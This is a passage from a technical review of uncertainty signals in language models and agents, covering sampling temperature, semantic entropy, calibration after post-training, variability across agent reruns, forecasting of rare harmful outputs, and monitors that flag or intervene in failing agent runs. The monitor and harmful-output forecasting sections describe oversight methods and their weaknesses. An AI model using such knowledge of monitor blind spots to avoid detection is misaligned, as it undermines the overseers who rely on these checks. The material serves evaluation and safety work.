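At T = 0.5, more than half of the shaky questions produce ten identical answers, so they look just like the firm ones. At T = 2, the firm questions also produce a lot of disagreement, so the two kinds are harder to separate. The middle temperature separates them best. With unlimited samples, the AUROC would be 1 at all three temperatures.

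The best temperature depends on the model's distributions. If a model is very sure of nearly everything, its samples will differ only at a higher temperature, which would fit the high values Lamb and colleagues found for Qwen. But with real vocabularies, a high temperature also brings in tokens that make no sense, as described earlier.

The other remedy is to draw more samples, but Lamb and colleagues found that this helped little. For Llama on Natural Questions, the AUROC hardly changed between five and 25 samples per question. Calibration improved, but mostly up to about ten samples.

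An engineer can use one temperature to generate the answer that users see and another to generate the samples used to check it. Disagreement between these samples may then predict errors better, but it no longer measures how much the deployed system's answers vary.

### Uncertainty during a chain of reasoning

*Entropy Trajectory Shape Predicts LLM Reasoning Reliability* (Zhao, 2026) tested whether a model's uncertainty about the final answer falls as it writes its reasoning step by step.

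Zhao had a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model solve 300 school arithmetic problems from the GSM8K collection, writing one solution to each at a temperature of 0.1. After every step, a program drew five quick completions of the solution so far and calculated the entropy of their final answers. A solution counted as "monotone" if this entropy never rose by more than 0.01 from one step to the next.

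The main test drew the completions at T = 0.7, and Zhao then repeated it at three other temperatures.

| T of the completions | Share monotone | Accuracy, monotone | Accuracy, others | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 70% | 70.3% | 47.3% | 23.1 |
| 0.5 | 71% | 68.9% | 52.3% | 16.6 |
| 0.7 | 74% | 68.8% | 46.9% | 21.9 |
| 1.0 | 72% | 68.7% | 54.2% | 14.4 |

The gap is large at every temperature. Its standard error is about six points, so the differences between the rows may be chance. A stable gap makes sense because the method compares entropies from the same question at the same temperature. If a higher temperature raises them all by a similar factor, the direction of change from step to step stays the same. The size of the total fall in entropy did not predict correct answers (rank correlation −0.06).

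The size of the gap is less reliable than the table suggests. Three further runs with different random seeds gave gaps of 5 to 14 points, with an average of 9. In a larger run on all 1,319 GSM8K problems the gap was 11.5 points, and on 500 harder mathematics problems it was 33.3. The larger GSM8K run implies an overall accuracy of about 90%, compared with 63% for the first 300 problems. That difference is too large to be due to random sampling, so the two runs must have differed in some other way.

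Simple agreement between samples did at least as well. Zhao sampled three complete solutions per problem and kept the 74% of problems on which the solutions agreed most. The majority answer was right on 70.6% of these problems, compared with 68.8% for the monotone solutions. The three solutions took about 830 tokens per problem, while the step-by-step method took an estimated 1,500.

The preprint also reports that token confidence becomes less well calibrated as the reasoning goes on, with calibration error rising from 0.186 at the first step to 0.312 at the eighth. This rise probably comes more from the difficulty of the problems than from a change in the tokens. Zhao converted the log-probabilities into confidence values with a formula that put all 300 problems between 0.802 and 0.818 at the first step, so the error of 0.186 is little more than the difference between 0.81 and the overall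 accuracy of 0.63. Only long solutions have an eighth step, and these tend to be for harder problems. If confidence stayed near 0.81, an accuracy of about 50% on those problems would produce the higher error.

### Combining confidence with agreement

Token confidence looks better for text than it did for robots. Vashurin and colleagues compared several scores on three language models, using four collections of questions that included trivia, school arithmetic and multiple choice. They also tested CoCoA, which multiplies a token-confidence score by the mean dissimilarity between the chosen answer and the other samples:

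warning score = token-confidence score × mean dissimilarity

They graded each score by the prediction-rejection ratio, which measures how much the remaining answers improve as a system discards those with the highest warning scores. Discarding at random gives 0, and a perfect ordering gives 1.

| Score | Llama | Mistral | Falcon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.397 | 0.482 | 0.479 |
| Perplexity (based on the average token) | 0.532 | 0.587 | 0.627 |
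| Perplexity × dissimilarity | 0.571 | 0.613 | 0.647 |

Perplexity needs only one output, yet it clearly beat semantic entropy on all three models. Vashurin and colleagues suggest this is because perplexity scores the particular answer a user receives, while semantic entropy describes the whole range of answers the model might give. Combining the two kinds of signal added another 0.02 to 0.04. The gains were larger in translation, but in summarisation with Llama the combination did slightly worse than perplexity alone (0.450 against 0.458).

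These were base models, trained only to predict text and not yet to follow instructions. Token confidence outperformed semantic entropy on them, but it may not on the chat models that most people use.

Multiplying the two scores has an advantage over adding them when the temperature changes. If a new temperature doubles every dissimilarity, it also doubles every product, so the ranking stays the same. Adding the scores would give the dissimilarity more weight. Multiplying also worked better than adding in Vashurin and colleagues' tests.

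The product is zero whenever all the samples are identical, whatever the token probabilities. At a low temperature, a system that uses the product may therefore be unable to rank many questions that it could still rank by token confidence.

### Errors that the model repeats

Multiplying the two signals doesn't help with the model that always answers "Sydney" when asked for the capital of Australia, because neither signal indicates that the answer is wrong.

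Such errors limit how well disagreement can separate right answers from wrong ones. Suppose all samples agree for 30% of the wrong answers and 80% of the right ones. Those wrong answers tie with most of the right ones and appear more certain than the rest. Even if the score orders everything else perfectly, its AUROC can't exceed 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.82. Drawing more samples will not raise this limit if the model always gives the same answer to those questions.

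The results from Lamb and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how much a model's samples agree when its answer is wrong. Qwen answered about a third of the Natural Questions correctly. At what was probably T = 1, the calibration error was 0.32 when the largest group's share of the samples was used as the confidence. If all of this error was overconfidence, the largest group contained about 65% of the samples on average. Even if the samples agreed completely whenever the answer was right, the largest group would still have averaged about 48% when it was wrong. At the other fixed setting, probably T = 0.5, the same calculation gives at least 73%.

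Zhao's method has the same weakness. Of the 221 monotone solutions, 69 led to a wrong answer. Entropy fell slightly more overall in wrong solutions than in right ones (0.68 compared with 0.59), which suggests that the model sometimes became steadily more certain of a mistake.

Raising the temperature helps detect a wrong answer only if the model gives the right answer some probability. Suppose that a model is asked for the capital of Australia, that "Sydney" leads "Canberra" by 8 in the logits, and that no other token matters. "Canberra" then has a probability of 0.03% at T = 1 and 1.8% at T = 2. Ten samples would include it at least once in 0.3% of cases at T = 1 and 17% at T = 2. With a large enough lead, "Canberra" would rarely appear at either temperature.

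Comparing a model's answer with a different model's can reveal an error that the first model always repeats. This comparison is a crude measure of the disagreement between versions in the variance split. It works less well the more often the two models make the same mistakes.

- If their errors are independent and they give the same wrong answer half of the time when both are wrong, the second model disagrees with 90% of the first model's errors and 20% of its right answers. The AUROC is 0.85.
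- If the second model is wrong on 80% of the first model's errors, and gives the same wrong answer in three quarters of those cases, it disagrees with only 40% of the errors and 5% of the right answers. The AUROC falls to about 0.68.

Models trained on much the same text may well make many of the same mistakes. An engineer who wants to use one model to check another should therefore measure how often both give the same wrong answer, because their separate accuracies don't show this.

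The ceiling also doesn't apply to a learned predictor that uses the model's internal activations, since two answers with the same output probabilities can come from different activations. But such a predictor needs labelled answers for training, and it is worth testing on kinds of question that were not in its training data, because the results in *SAFE* were weaker on new robot tasks.

### How post-training changes the signals

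Developers first train a language model to predict text, then adjust it to follow instructions and give answers people prefer. This second stage, called post-training, can change both token confidence and disagreement between samples even when the temperature stays the same.

Before post-training, agreement between a model's samples can be a good guide to accuracy. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, ran more than 650 tests on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They drew 50 answers per question at T = 1, grouped them by meaning and treated the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence. Nearly all base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, in a word or a sentence. If 70% of the samples agreed, the shared answer was right about 70% of the time. Small models were about as well calibrated as large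 ones.

Nakkiran and colleagues propose an explanation based on the training objective. Pre-training minimises cross-entropy, the average negative log-probability that the model gives to the text that comes next. Suppose that in some type of situation answer A is right 70% of the time and answer B 30%. A model that gives them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 has an average loss of 0.61, while one that gives them 0.9 and 0.1 has a loss of 0.76. So an overconfident model could reduce its loss by lowering the probability of all the ways to phrase answer A, and training should make that change if it is easy to learn.

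To make this adjustment, the model needs some internal estimate, before it writes the first word, of how likely it is to end up with answer A. Nakkiran and colleagues tested this by training small add-ons to predict a model's own distribution of answers from the question alone. Models whose distributions were easier to predict tended to be better calibrated. The researchers have proved some steps of their argument, but others remain conjecture.

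This calibration is specific to T = 1. If two answers differ in a single token and have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 at T = 1, the first has a probability of 0.84 at T = 0.5, but it is still right only 70% of the time. Lowering the temperature of a calibrated model therefore makes it overconfident.

Post-training often has a similar effect. Lamb and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 as evidence that training on human preferences can damage calibration. *Calibrating Language Models With Adaptive Temperature Scaling* (2024) also calls the damage significant. In the newer tests by Nakkiran and colleagues, many instruction-tuned models were overconfident.

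They also compared three models based on Mistral-7B. The base model and a version trained to imitate example answers were both fairly well calibrated. A third version, trained further on pairs of preferred and rejected answers using direct preference optimisation, was much worse calibrated. This fits the explanation, since imitation uses cross-entropy and preference optimisation does not. But the comparison covers only one family of models, and the theory doesn't imply that other training objectives always ruin calibration.

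The temperatures fitted by Lamb and colleagues are also consistent with this pattern. All three of their models had been through post-training, and every fitted temperature in the paper is at least 1.00. A temperature above 1 flattens a distribution that training may have made too sharp. But the right temperature varies by dataset. For Qwen, it was 1.80 on TriviaQA and 2.41 on Natural Questions. Users of the newest Claude models can't apply this correction through the interface described earlier, because it allows only T = 1.

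Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models became underconfident when they wrote out their reasoning on mathematics problems. On GSM8K, the most common answer was almost always right, even when many of the samples disagreed with it. Instruction-tuned models that wrote out their reasoning were also underconfident on GSM8K, but they were overconfident on a harder set of problems. So an answer with 60% agreement may be almost certainly right in one setting and doubtful in another, and a threshold chosen for direct answers can't simply be reused for a model that reasons first.

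### When training rewards confidence or agreement

Rewarding only correct answers can be enough to make a model overconfident. Suppose that, given what a model has learned, answer A has a 70% chance of being right and answer B has a 30% chance. If the model samples them in those proportions, it is right 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). If it always answers A, it is right 70% of the time. Training that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one therefore favours always answering A. The model's samples then agree completely, although the chance of error is still 30%. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) makes the same criticism, that this kind of training does not penalise confident wrong answers.

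A reward for confidence has an effect that is mathematically close to lowering the temperature. Reinforcement learning often maximises the average reward minus β times the divergence KL(π ‖ π₀), where π₀ is the original model and π the new one. The solution gives each answer y a probability

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp(r(y) / β)

where r(y) is the reward. If the reward is c log π₀(y), so that an answer earns more when the original model was more confident in it, this becomes

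π(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(1 + c/β)

For a single-token answer, this formula gives exactly the original model at a temperature of β / (β + c). If c equals β, the new model at T = 1 behaves like the original at T = 0.5. For longer answers the match is not exact, because the formula sharpens the probabilities of whole answers, while temperature sharpens the probabilities of each token separately.

Rewarding agreement can go further, making a model more consistent in a wrong answer. If training gives one point to the most common answer among the model's samples, with β = 0.5, the odds of that answer against each other answer rise by a factor of e², or about 7.4. A wrong answer that starts at 60%, against 40% for the right one, reaches 92% after one round of training. A second round that starts from the new model raises it to 99%. Ten samples at T = 1 would then all give the wrong answer about 89% of the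 time, compared with 0.6% before training.

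## Spread of behaviour over many steps

A language-model agent works in a loop. The model reads the task and everything so far, writes reasoning and calls a tool, such as a search engine or a command line. A program adds the tool's result to the text and runs the model again. Because the model samples every token, two runs of the same task can diverge at any step and end differently. An engineer who has watched one run would like to use its token probabilities to predict what other runs would have done.

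### Counting what happens on reruns

Running an agent repeatedly and counting the different action sequences and final answers measures the spread of its behaviour directly. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, did this with 8,000 runs. Four models each answered 200 HotpotQA questions ten times at a temperature of 0.7. Each question requires combining facts from several paragraphs, and the agent could search for document titles, open a document or submit an answer. The ten runs on a question contained an average of 2.3 different action sequences for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 2.4 for GPT-5, 3.2 for Gemini 3 Pro and 4.2 for Llama 3.1 70B.

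Two runs of an agent can take different actions and reach the same answer, so actions often vary more between runs than answers do. The answers may be all that matters if the agent only answers questions, but its actions matter too if it can delete files or send messages.

Both counts depend on the number of runs. If a behaviour has a 5% chance of appearing in each run, there is about a 60% chance that it will not appear in ten runs, and it takes 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A count from five runs is therefore not comparable with a count from ten.

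Mehta varied the temperature only in a small side test, with 20 questions and five runs each. The table gives the average number of distinct sequences.

| Model | T = 0 | T = 0.3 | T = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.3 | 2.1 | 3.3 |

No model's accuracy changed by more than two points. Llama still varied at T = 0, so some of its spread came from the servers rather than from sampling. GPT-5's count hardly moved, as would happen if the service ignored the temperature setting.

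In one case, a service ignored the temperature setting. At T = 0.7, Gemini at first produced identical action sequences in more than 99% of runs, and it began to vary only after Mehta also set top-p to 0.95. Lowering top-p normally reduces variety, so the change must have come from how the service handled its settings. Without this check, Gemini's runs would have shown almost no disagreement, which a reader could easily have mistaken for certainty.

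### How small chances add up

Suppose that at every step an agent has a 2% chance of an action that changes the final outcome. The chance of avoiding all such actions over n steps is 0.98ⁿ. That is 90% for five steps, 55% for 30 steps and 20% for 80 steps. (A real agent can also recover from a deviation, which this calculation ignores.)

Average token confidence does not show this growth. If each step were a single token, the mean negative log-probability along the undisturbed path would be 0.02 for both the five-step and 80-step runs. The sum would rise from 0.10 to 1.62, and it is the right measure here because e^(−1.62) is the 20% chance that the 80-step run has no deviation.

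In practice, most of the sum comes from wording. An 80-step run with 200 tokens per step and an average negative log-probability of 0.3 has a total of 4,800, of which the choices that affect the outcome contribute 1.62. If the tools always return the same results, the entropy of the final outcomes can't exceed the expected total entropy of the tokens. But a limit in the thousands is useless when two equally likely outcomes have an entropy of only 0.69.

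The effect of temperature also compounds over steps. If each step is a choice between two tokens with a 2% chance of deviation at T = 1, that chance falls to 0.4% at T = 0.7, and the chance of at least one deviation in 80 steps falls from 80% to 26%. Agent studies that use different temperatures may therefore find very different amounts of spread for the same model.

Mehta found that questions with longer runs had more distinct action sequences, with rank correlations between 0.50 and 0.74. This fits the calculation, although hard questions could also cause both the longer runs and the additional sequences.

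### Resampling from points within a text

Repeating whole runs shows how much the outcomes vary, but not where the runs diverge. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024), Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues introduced a way to find these points. They had GPT-3.5 write one step-by-step answer to a question. At each token, they listed the alternatives with a probability of at least 5%, put each one in place of the original token and sampled 30 completions. A second model extracted the final answers, giving a distribution of answers for every position in the text. The method used about a million tokens per question, so they analysed only 30 questions from each of seven tasks.

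One question depended on identifying an American actress born on 19 June 1972. In completions sampled from the beginning, the most common final answer was Robin Tunney, which was correct. At token 34 the model named Mia Sara, and from then on almost every completion gave her as the answer. An estimate of confidence would have been about 40% at the first token and about 100% at the last. The high confidence at the end therefore applied to completions of this particular text, and rerunning the question could easily have produced a different answer.

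Token probabilities do limit how sharply the outcome can change at one position. Suppose that a token has probability p. Write A for the chance of some final answer after that token, and B for its average chance after the alternatives. Before the token, the chance is pA + (1 − p)B, so producing the token changes it by

A − [pA + (1 − p)B] = (1 − p)(A − B)

Sampling a token with probability p can change the probability of an answer by at most 1 − p. A token with a probability of 98% can therefore change it by at most two percentage points. A token with a probability of 54% can change it by up to 46 points, but may have no effect, for instance if the choice is between "so" and "therefore". A single token can change the answer's probability sharply only if the model gave that token a low probability, but a low probability doesn't show that such a change happened.

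Bigelow and colleagues found only a very slight positive correlation between a token's probability and the estimated chance that the outcomes shifted there, and many of the clearest shifts were at high-probability tokens. By the algebra above, a large sudden shift can't occur at a nearly certain token, so their method probably misplaced some shifts or picked up noise. For example, "Sara" is almost certain once the model has written "Mia", so placing a shift at "Mia" one token late would put it at a high-probability token.

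Noise may come from weighting each sampled completion by its probability. If the completions were drawn at T = 1, this weighting counts their probabilities twice, which favours likely completions much as a lower temperature would. It also lets a few of the 30 completions dominate the result.

They also estimated how often sampling would leave the original path. At each position they added up the probabilities of the alternatives that changed the final answers substantially. (With two possible answers, this meant a change of about 42 points.) Calling this sum h_t, the chance of getting through the whole text without such a change is

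S = (1 − h_1)(1 − h_2) … (1 − h_n)

The printed formula would make S rise with length, but the reported curves fall, so the formula is probably a misprint. The average S was between 0.13 and 0.33 in the seven tasks, which suggests that small chances do add up in real text. But one task, a simple puzzle about coin flips, had an average S of 0.20, and Bigelow and colleagues describe most of its outcomes as fixed from the start. If so, replacing a token should rarely change them, which is hard to reconcile with an S of 0.20. The true values of S may be higher.

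Resampling takes far too much compute for routine monitoring, so Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, tried to predict its results from a model's internal activations. They resampled ten of Llama-3.2 3B's answers to mathematics questions and trained a linear predictor to estimate, at each token, the distribution of final answers. They measured its error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for a perfect prediction.

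| Prediction based on | Error |
|---|---|
| Llama's own activations | 0.11 |
| Activations of another model reading the same text | 0.19 |
| All probability on the most common answer | 0.85 |
| Equal probability for every answer | 1.53 |

Activations from a different model, Gemma-2 2B, gave most of the same improvement, so much of the information is in the text itself. Llama's own activations added something, but the test was easy. Zur and colleagues tested the predictor on held-out tokens, apparently from the same questions it was trained on. Neighbouring tokens usually have nearly the same distribution of outcomes, so a predictor can do well by interpolating within a text, but it may not work on a new question.

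They also tried to steer the model towards a chosen answer by changing its activations. In their main example, this worked fairly well until the model wrote the word "loss", which settled the answer, and it almost never worked afterwards. Across positions, success correlated moderately (0.57) with the answer's original probability. *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (2026) also finds information about future behaviour in activations partway through a model's reasoning, and rules out resampling in deployment because that would take too much compute. Such a predictor takes little compute to run, but training it requires resampling.

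### Estimating rare behaviour from output probabilities

An engineer who knows exactly which output to look for can use token probabilities to measure the spread directly, without waiting for that output to turn up in a sample. The probability of a text is the product of its token probabilities, and calculating it takes only a single pass through the model.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used this to estimate how often a model would give harmful instructions after release. They call the chance that a query produces the behaviour its elicitation probability. If n queries have elicitation probabilities p_1 to p_n and the model answers each one once, the chance of at least one harmful answer is

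1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2) … (1 − p_n)

The earlier calculation for steps also applies to queries. Much of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, and a small test is unlikely to include them. Jones and colleagues converted each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and assumed that for high scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a score falls along a straight line as the score rises. They fitted the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extrapolated to higher scores.

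For example, suppose that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability p of at least one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a p of at least one in 10,000. Then −log p falls from 13.8 to 9.2, about two thirds of its previous value. If it shrinks by the same factor with each further tenfold increase in queries, it reaches 6.1 for the top query in 10,000 and 4.1 for the top query in 100,000, which correspond to probabilities of 0.2% and 1.7%. A test of 1,000 queries would probably show no harmful answer, but the worst query in a deployment of 100,000 would produce one about once in 60 attempts.

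The researchers used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to make forecasts for up to 90,000. The forecast for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% had an average error of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude. The method underestimated the probability in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

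The forecasts assume that the test queries and the later queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues ensured this by having another model write all the queries at a temperature of 1 and then dividing them into groups. Real users may ask different things and may try another approach when one fails.

The forecasts also depend on the answering model's sampling settings, because an elicitation probability applies only to the distribution of outputs produced by a particular temperature, top-p and other settings. Suppose a harmful answer depends on a single token whose logit is 10 below that of the only alternative. At T = 1 the answer has a probability of about one in 22,000, and 100,000 attempts will almost certainly produce it. At T = 0.5 the probability is about one in 500 million. A forecast from raw log-probabilities, which describe T = 1, would be far too high for a system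 running at T = 0.5.

In most of their experiments, the researchers calculated the probability of one sentence or keyword. A model can phrase the same instructions in many other ways, so the probability of one sentence can be much lower than the probability of the behaviour as a whole. This is a larger problem for agents, because many sequences of actions can lead to a harmful result.

### Disagreement between runs as a warning of failure

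Mehta found that when ten runs of a question produced at most two different action sequences, accuracy was 82% to 87%, depending on the model. When they produced four or more, it was 41% to 65%. Some of this gap exists because some questions are harder than others.

The table shows how well disagreement between runs predicted a wrong majority answer. The scores in the middle column are based on ten complete runs, and those in the last column are based only on how often the runs agreed at the second step.

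| Model | AUROC, complete runs | AUROC, second step |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| GPT-5 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.78 | 0.58 |

The middle column is slightly optimistic, because Mehta reports the best of several disagreement scores for each model. Claude's majority answer was wrong on only about 33 questions, so the AUROC for Claude has a standard error of about 0.06. Mehta reports no AUROC values for other temperatures, so the study can't show whether 0.7 is a good choice.

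Disagreement can still help in deciding when to withhold an answer. Llama, Claude and GPT-5 were right 87% to 88% of the time when three runs gave the same answer, compared with 74% to 82% for a single run. The three runs agreed on 54% to 62% of questions. Gemini's accuracy rose only from 72% to 73% when its three answers agreed. But the number of different action sequences predicted its errors better than any score predicted the other models' errors. Its runs apparently often reached the same wrong answer by different paths.

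Taking the majority answer of three runs, without withholding any answers, improved accuracy by at most two points. Many errors occurred in every run, as with the model that always answers "Sydney". About 61% of Claude's errors were on questions where it used at most two action sequences, compared with 25% of Llama's.

On other tasks, results vary more between runs. Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, analysed runs of 22 models on 108 office, programming and research tasks from the Toolathlon collection. Most models had tried each task three times. Of 2,286 combinations of model and task, 286 succeeded every time, 1,485 failed every time, and 515 (22.5%) succeeded on some runs and failed on others.

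Using only three runs undercounts the combinations with mixed results, because an agent that succeeds 80% of the time will still get the same result in all three runs 52% of the time. In these counts, 47% of successful runs came from combinations that also failed at least once, so one success is weak evidence that the agent can repeat it. Lee argues that many failures are due to unreliable behaviour rather than a lack of ability, but only 15% of the failed runs in this collection came from these mixed combinations. The rest came from combinations that never succeeded.

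### Early and late signals in a single run

Several complete runs take several times as much computation as one, and they reveal a problem only after the agent has acted. A warning from the first half of a single run would be more useful. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the usual signals can provide such a warning. Five open-weight models answered questions from three collections, two that require long web searches and one that requires expert knowledge. The models ran at a fixed temperature of 1 and top-p 0.95, with up to 80 tool calls.

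The researchers recorded four scores based on token probabilities and also had the model state its confidence at each step as a number from 0 to 100. Halfway through the runs, no score had an average AUROC above 0.60, and 90% of the way through, all were still below 0.70. At the last step, stated confidence reached 0.85.

At the halfway point, 68% of the runs with stated confidence below 80 went on to fail. Since 62% of all runs failed, stopping runs below that threshold would have been little better than stopping them at random. At the last step, 95% of the runs below 80 failed, and these made up 46% of all failures.

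For two of the models, Li and colleagues also measured disagreement among the answers from eight complete runs. The table averages the results for those two models on the three collections.

| Score at the end | Runs needed | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence at the last step | 1 | 0.84 |
| Semantic entropy, by counting answers | 8 | 0.82 |
| Perplexity of the last step | 1 | 0.75 |
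| Highest token entropy in the run | 1 | 0.71 |

Stated confidence did about as well as disagreement and used an eighth of the compute. On HotpotQA, Mehta found that disagreement did better, with an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.74, against 0.48 to 0.55 for confidence stated after the run. The two studies used different models, prompts and tasks. An agent may recognise its failure more easily after a fruitless web search than after misreading a paragraph, but neither study tests this.

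Li and colleagues attribute the weak early signals to changes of direction. An agent may doubt one line of search, drop it and succeed with another. They looked for phrases such as "let me try a different approach" and detected at least one change in 87% of the runs on one web collection. Confidence barely correlated with success before the last change, but the correlation rose to between 0.3 and 0.5 in the five steps after it.

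This explanation is probably incomplete. The steps after the last change are also closer to the end of the run, where confidence becomes more informative anyway. Early signals were also weak on the expert questions, even though only 37% of those runs contained a detected change.

Programming tasks were an exception. On TerminalBench 2.0, where agents work through a command line, stated confidence at the halfway point had an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.78 for three of the models. Agents changed direction less often on these tasks. Li and colleagues suggest that this is because commands change files, which limits what an agent can do next, while a search changes no files. The 89 tasks also differ in difficulty, which a model may be able to judge early on.

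In *From Sequence to Structure*, Ma, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested token signals over complete runs of six open-weight models on customer-service conversations, command-line work and general research questions. They conclude that the usual signals perform poorly on long tasks, but the results depend heavily on the model. The average AUROC of token entropy was 0.49 for GPT-OSS-120B, 0.56 for Qwen3.5-27B, 0.67 for MiniMax-M2.7 and 0.81 for Gemma-4-31B.

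In a preliminary test with Qwen3.5-27B, the probability of the whole output had an AUROC of 0.205 on airline tasks and 0.301 on shop tasks, so failed runs tended to have higher probabilities than successful ones. Ma and colleagues describe these AUROCs as close to guessing, but reversing the score would give 0.795 and 0.699. The pattern may be because the probability of a text falls with every token, which would give an agent that gives up early a higher score than one that finishes the job. The main results give an AUROC of 0.547 for the same model and score on the full set of customer-service tasks, which is hard to reconcile with the preliminary figures.

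Their own method links related steps in a run and carries uncertainty from earlier steps to later ones. Its average AUROC was 0.01 to 0.05 higher than that of the best alternative, depending on the model. On shorter problems, a single trace can be more informative. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* reports AUROC values of up to 0.807 from how the uncertainty signal changes as a model reasons about arithmetic and logic problems.

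Lee's mixed cases let us compare successful and failed runs of the same model on the same task. For each task, Lee listed the tools used in most of the successful runs by other model families, then measured how closely each run's tools matched the list. Successful runs matched slightly better than failed ones, by 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. The difference was not detectable in the first half of the runs and became clear only near the end. After a call to a tool off the list, the next call was 23 percentage points more likely to be off the list too.

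This suggests that runs drift apart gradually, but the measure could hardly have found an early difference, because the agent has made only about two calls after a tenth of a typical run. Lee also treats the drift as a cause of failure, although it may be a result, since a run that has already gone wrong may need unusual tools to recover. Lee estimates that restarting the third of runs with the poorest match, three quarters of the way through, would raise their success rate by 8.8 points.

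### When one run is enough

These studies' results are compatible because the signals measure different things. A token's probability applies to one draw, given the text so far. Early in a long run, the outcome still depends on many later draws and on what the tools return, which the token probabilities so far don't cover. Near the end, the text already contains the results of most of those draws. A signal can then indicate that this run has failed, but it may give little information about reruns, as with the actress whose name was almost certain by the end but far from certain at the start.

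Disagreement between complete runs includes the effect of every draw, so it measures the spread itself. Ten runs of a 32-step task take 320 steps. Stopping the runs early would avoid most of these steps, but Mehta's results for the second step suggest that it would also lose most of the information.

The number of different action sequences measures disagreement across all runs of a task. Every run therefore gets the same score, and the within-task AUROC is exactly 0.5, no better than chance. In Lee's mixed cases, this number would show that the agent is unreliable but not which runs succeeded. Checking each answer against the majority helps only if the majority is right, and in 267 of the 515 mixed cases only one run in three succeeded.

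An engineer deciding whether to accept a finished run needs a signal from that run, and the last step is the best place to look for one. To decide whether an agent can do a task repeatedly without supervision, the engineer has to rerun the task at the deployed settings.

It is not yet known whether token confidence in one run could replace some of those reruns, because these agent studies mainly test how well signals predict failure. Mehta did compare stated confidence with disagreement between runs and found only a low correlation. Li and colleagues recorded token probabilities and ran every task eight times, so their data would allow the same comparison for token confidence.

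## How to test a signal before relying on it

Published results for token confidence and sample disagreement range from worse than guessing to quite accurate, depending on the model, the tasks and the sampling settings, so an engineer has to test a signal on the system that will use it. The steps below are in order because later steps rarely correct an earlier mistake, such as failing to record the temperature.

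### Name the decision and the failure

Acting on a signal can make a system worse even when the signal predicts failure well. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) tested a language model that judged whether an agent's run was going wrong and intervened if so. Its judgements had an AUROC of 0.94, but its interventions cut one agent model's success rate by 26 percentage points and hardly changed another's.

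Interventions rescue some failing runs but disrupt some that would have succeeded. Suppose a monitor flags 80% of failing runs and 15% of good ones, and intervening saves 30% of the flagged failing runs but ruins half of the flagged good ones. If the agent normally succeeds on 80% of tasks, intervening adds 4.8 percentage points to its success rate and subtracts 6.0. If the agent normally succeeds on only 40%, intervening adds 14.4 points and subtracts 3.0.

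Vasudev and colleagues propose estimating this balance from a pilot of 50 tasks. In their tests, the pilot correctly predicted that intervention would harm or not change performance on tasks the agents usually completed, and would improve it slightly (by 2.8 points) on a benchmark where they usually failed.

The decision also determines what the signal has to predict. An engineer deciding whether to accept a finished run needs a signal that separates good runs from bad runs of the same task, but a signal that identifies hard tasks is enough for deciding which tasks to give to a person.

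Testers should fix the definition of failure before they look at the signal, because the definition can change the results a great deal. Singh and colleagues, for example, counted 45% of their robot's candidate actions as violations under a flat force limit and 8.6% under their task-specific limits.

### Log every sampling setting

The record of each run should include the model version, temperature, top-p, top-k, effort level, length limit and number of samples. It should also include whether the log-probabilities are raw or processed, and the size of any added noise and where it enters. If a second model groups the answers by meaning, the record should include its version too.

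Without these records, nobody can sort the runs by setting, which the analysis below requires. Settings can also change without anyone editing the program. For example, vLLM's move from V0 to V1 changed the default meaning of "log-probability".

Another useful test is to send the same inputs at a low and a high value of each setting, to check that the setting has an effect. Mehta's Gemini runs were almost identical at T = 0.7 until Mehta also set top-p, so the logged temperature alone would have been misleading.

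### Measure at the deployed setting

Next, run each test task several times at exactly the settings the system will use, and record the score and outcome of every run. The repeats matter because only a task with both successes and failures can show whether a signal separates them. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability q, the chance that r runs include both outcomes is

1 − q^r − (1 − q)^r

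Ten independent runs have an 89% chance of including at least one failure if the task's success rate is 80%, but only a 40% chance if it is 95%.

The score must also come from a point in the run when the system could act on it. A live system can't tell when it is a quarter of the way through a run, because it doesn't know how long the run will last. In *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) rebuilt a published monitor called Automata. Its AUROC was 0.63 when tested a quarter of the way through each run, but 0.57 when tested after a fixed number of turns that showed it about as much of the run. The run's final length alone reached 0.61, so much of the difference probably arose because the quarter-way point depends on that length. Li and colleagues' halfway scores may be too high for the same reason,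 although they were already weak.

### Repeat at two or more other settings

Repeating the test at other temperatures shows how much temperature alone changes the score. This matters even for a system with a fixed temperature, because a software update or a change of model may later alter that setting. The engineer has to keep the results from different temperatures separate.

Suppose a program flags runs whose samples disagree. An engineer tests it on 100 runs at T = 0.3 and 100 at T = 1. At the lower temperature, 10 runs fail and the program flags 10. At the higher temperature, 40 fail and it flags 80. At each temperature, flagged runs fail at the same rate as unflagged runs.

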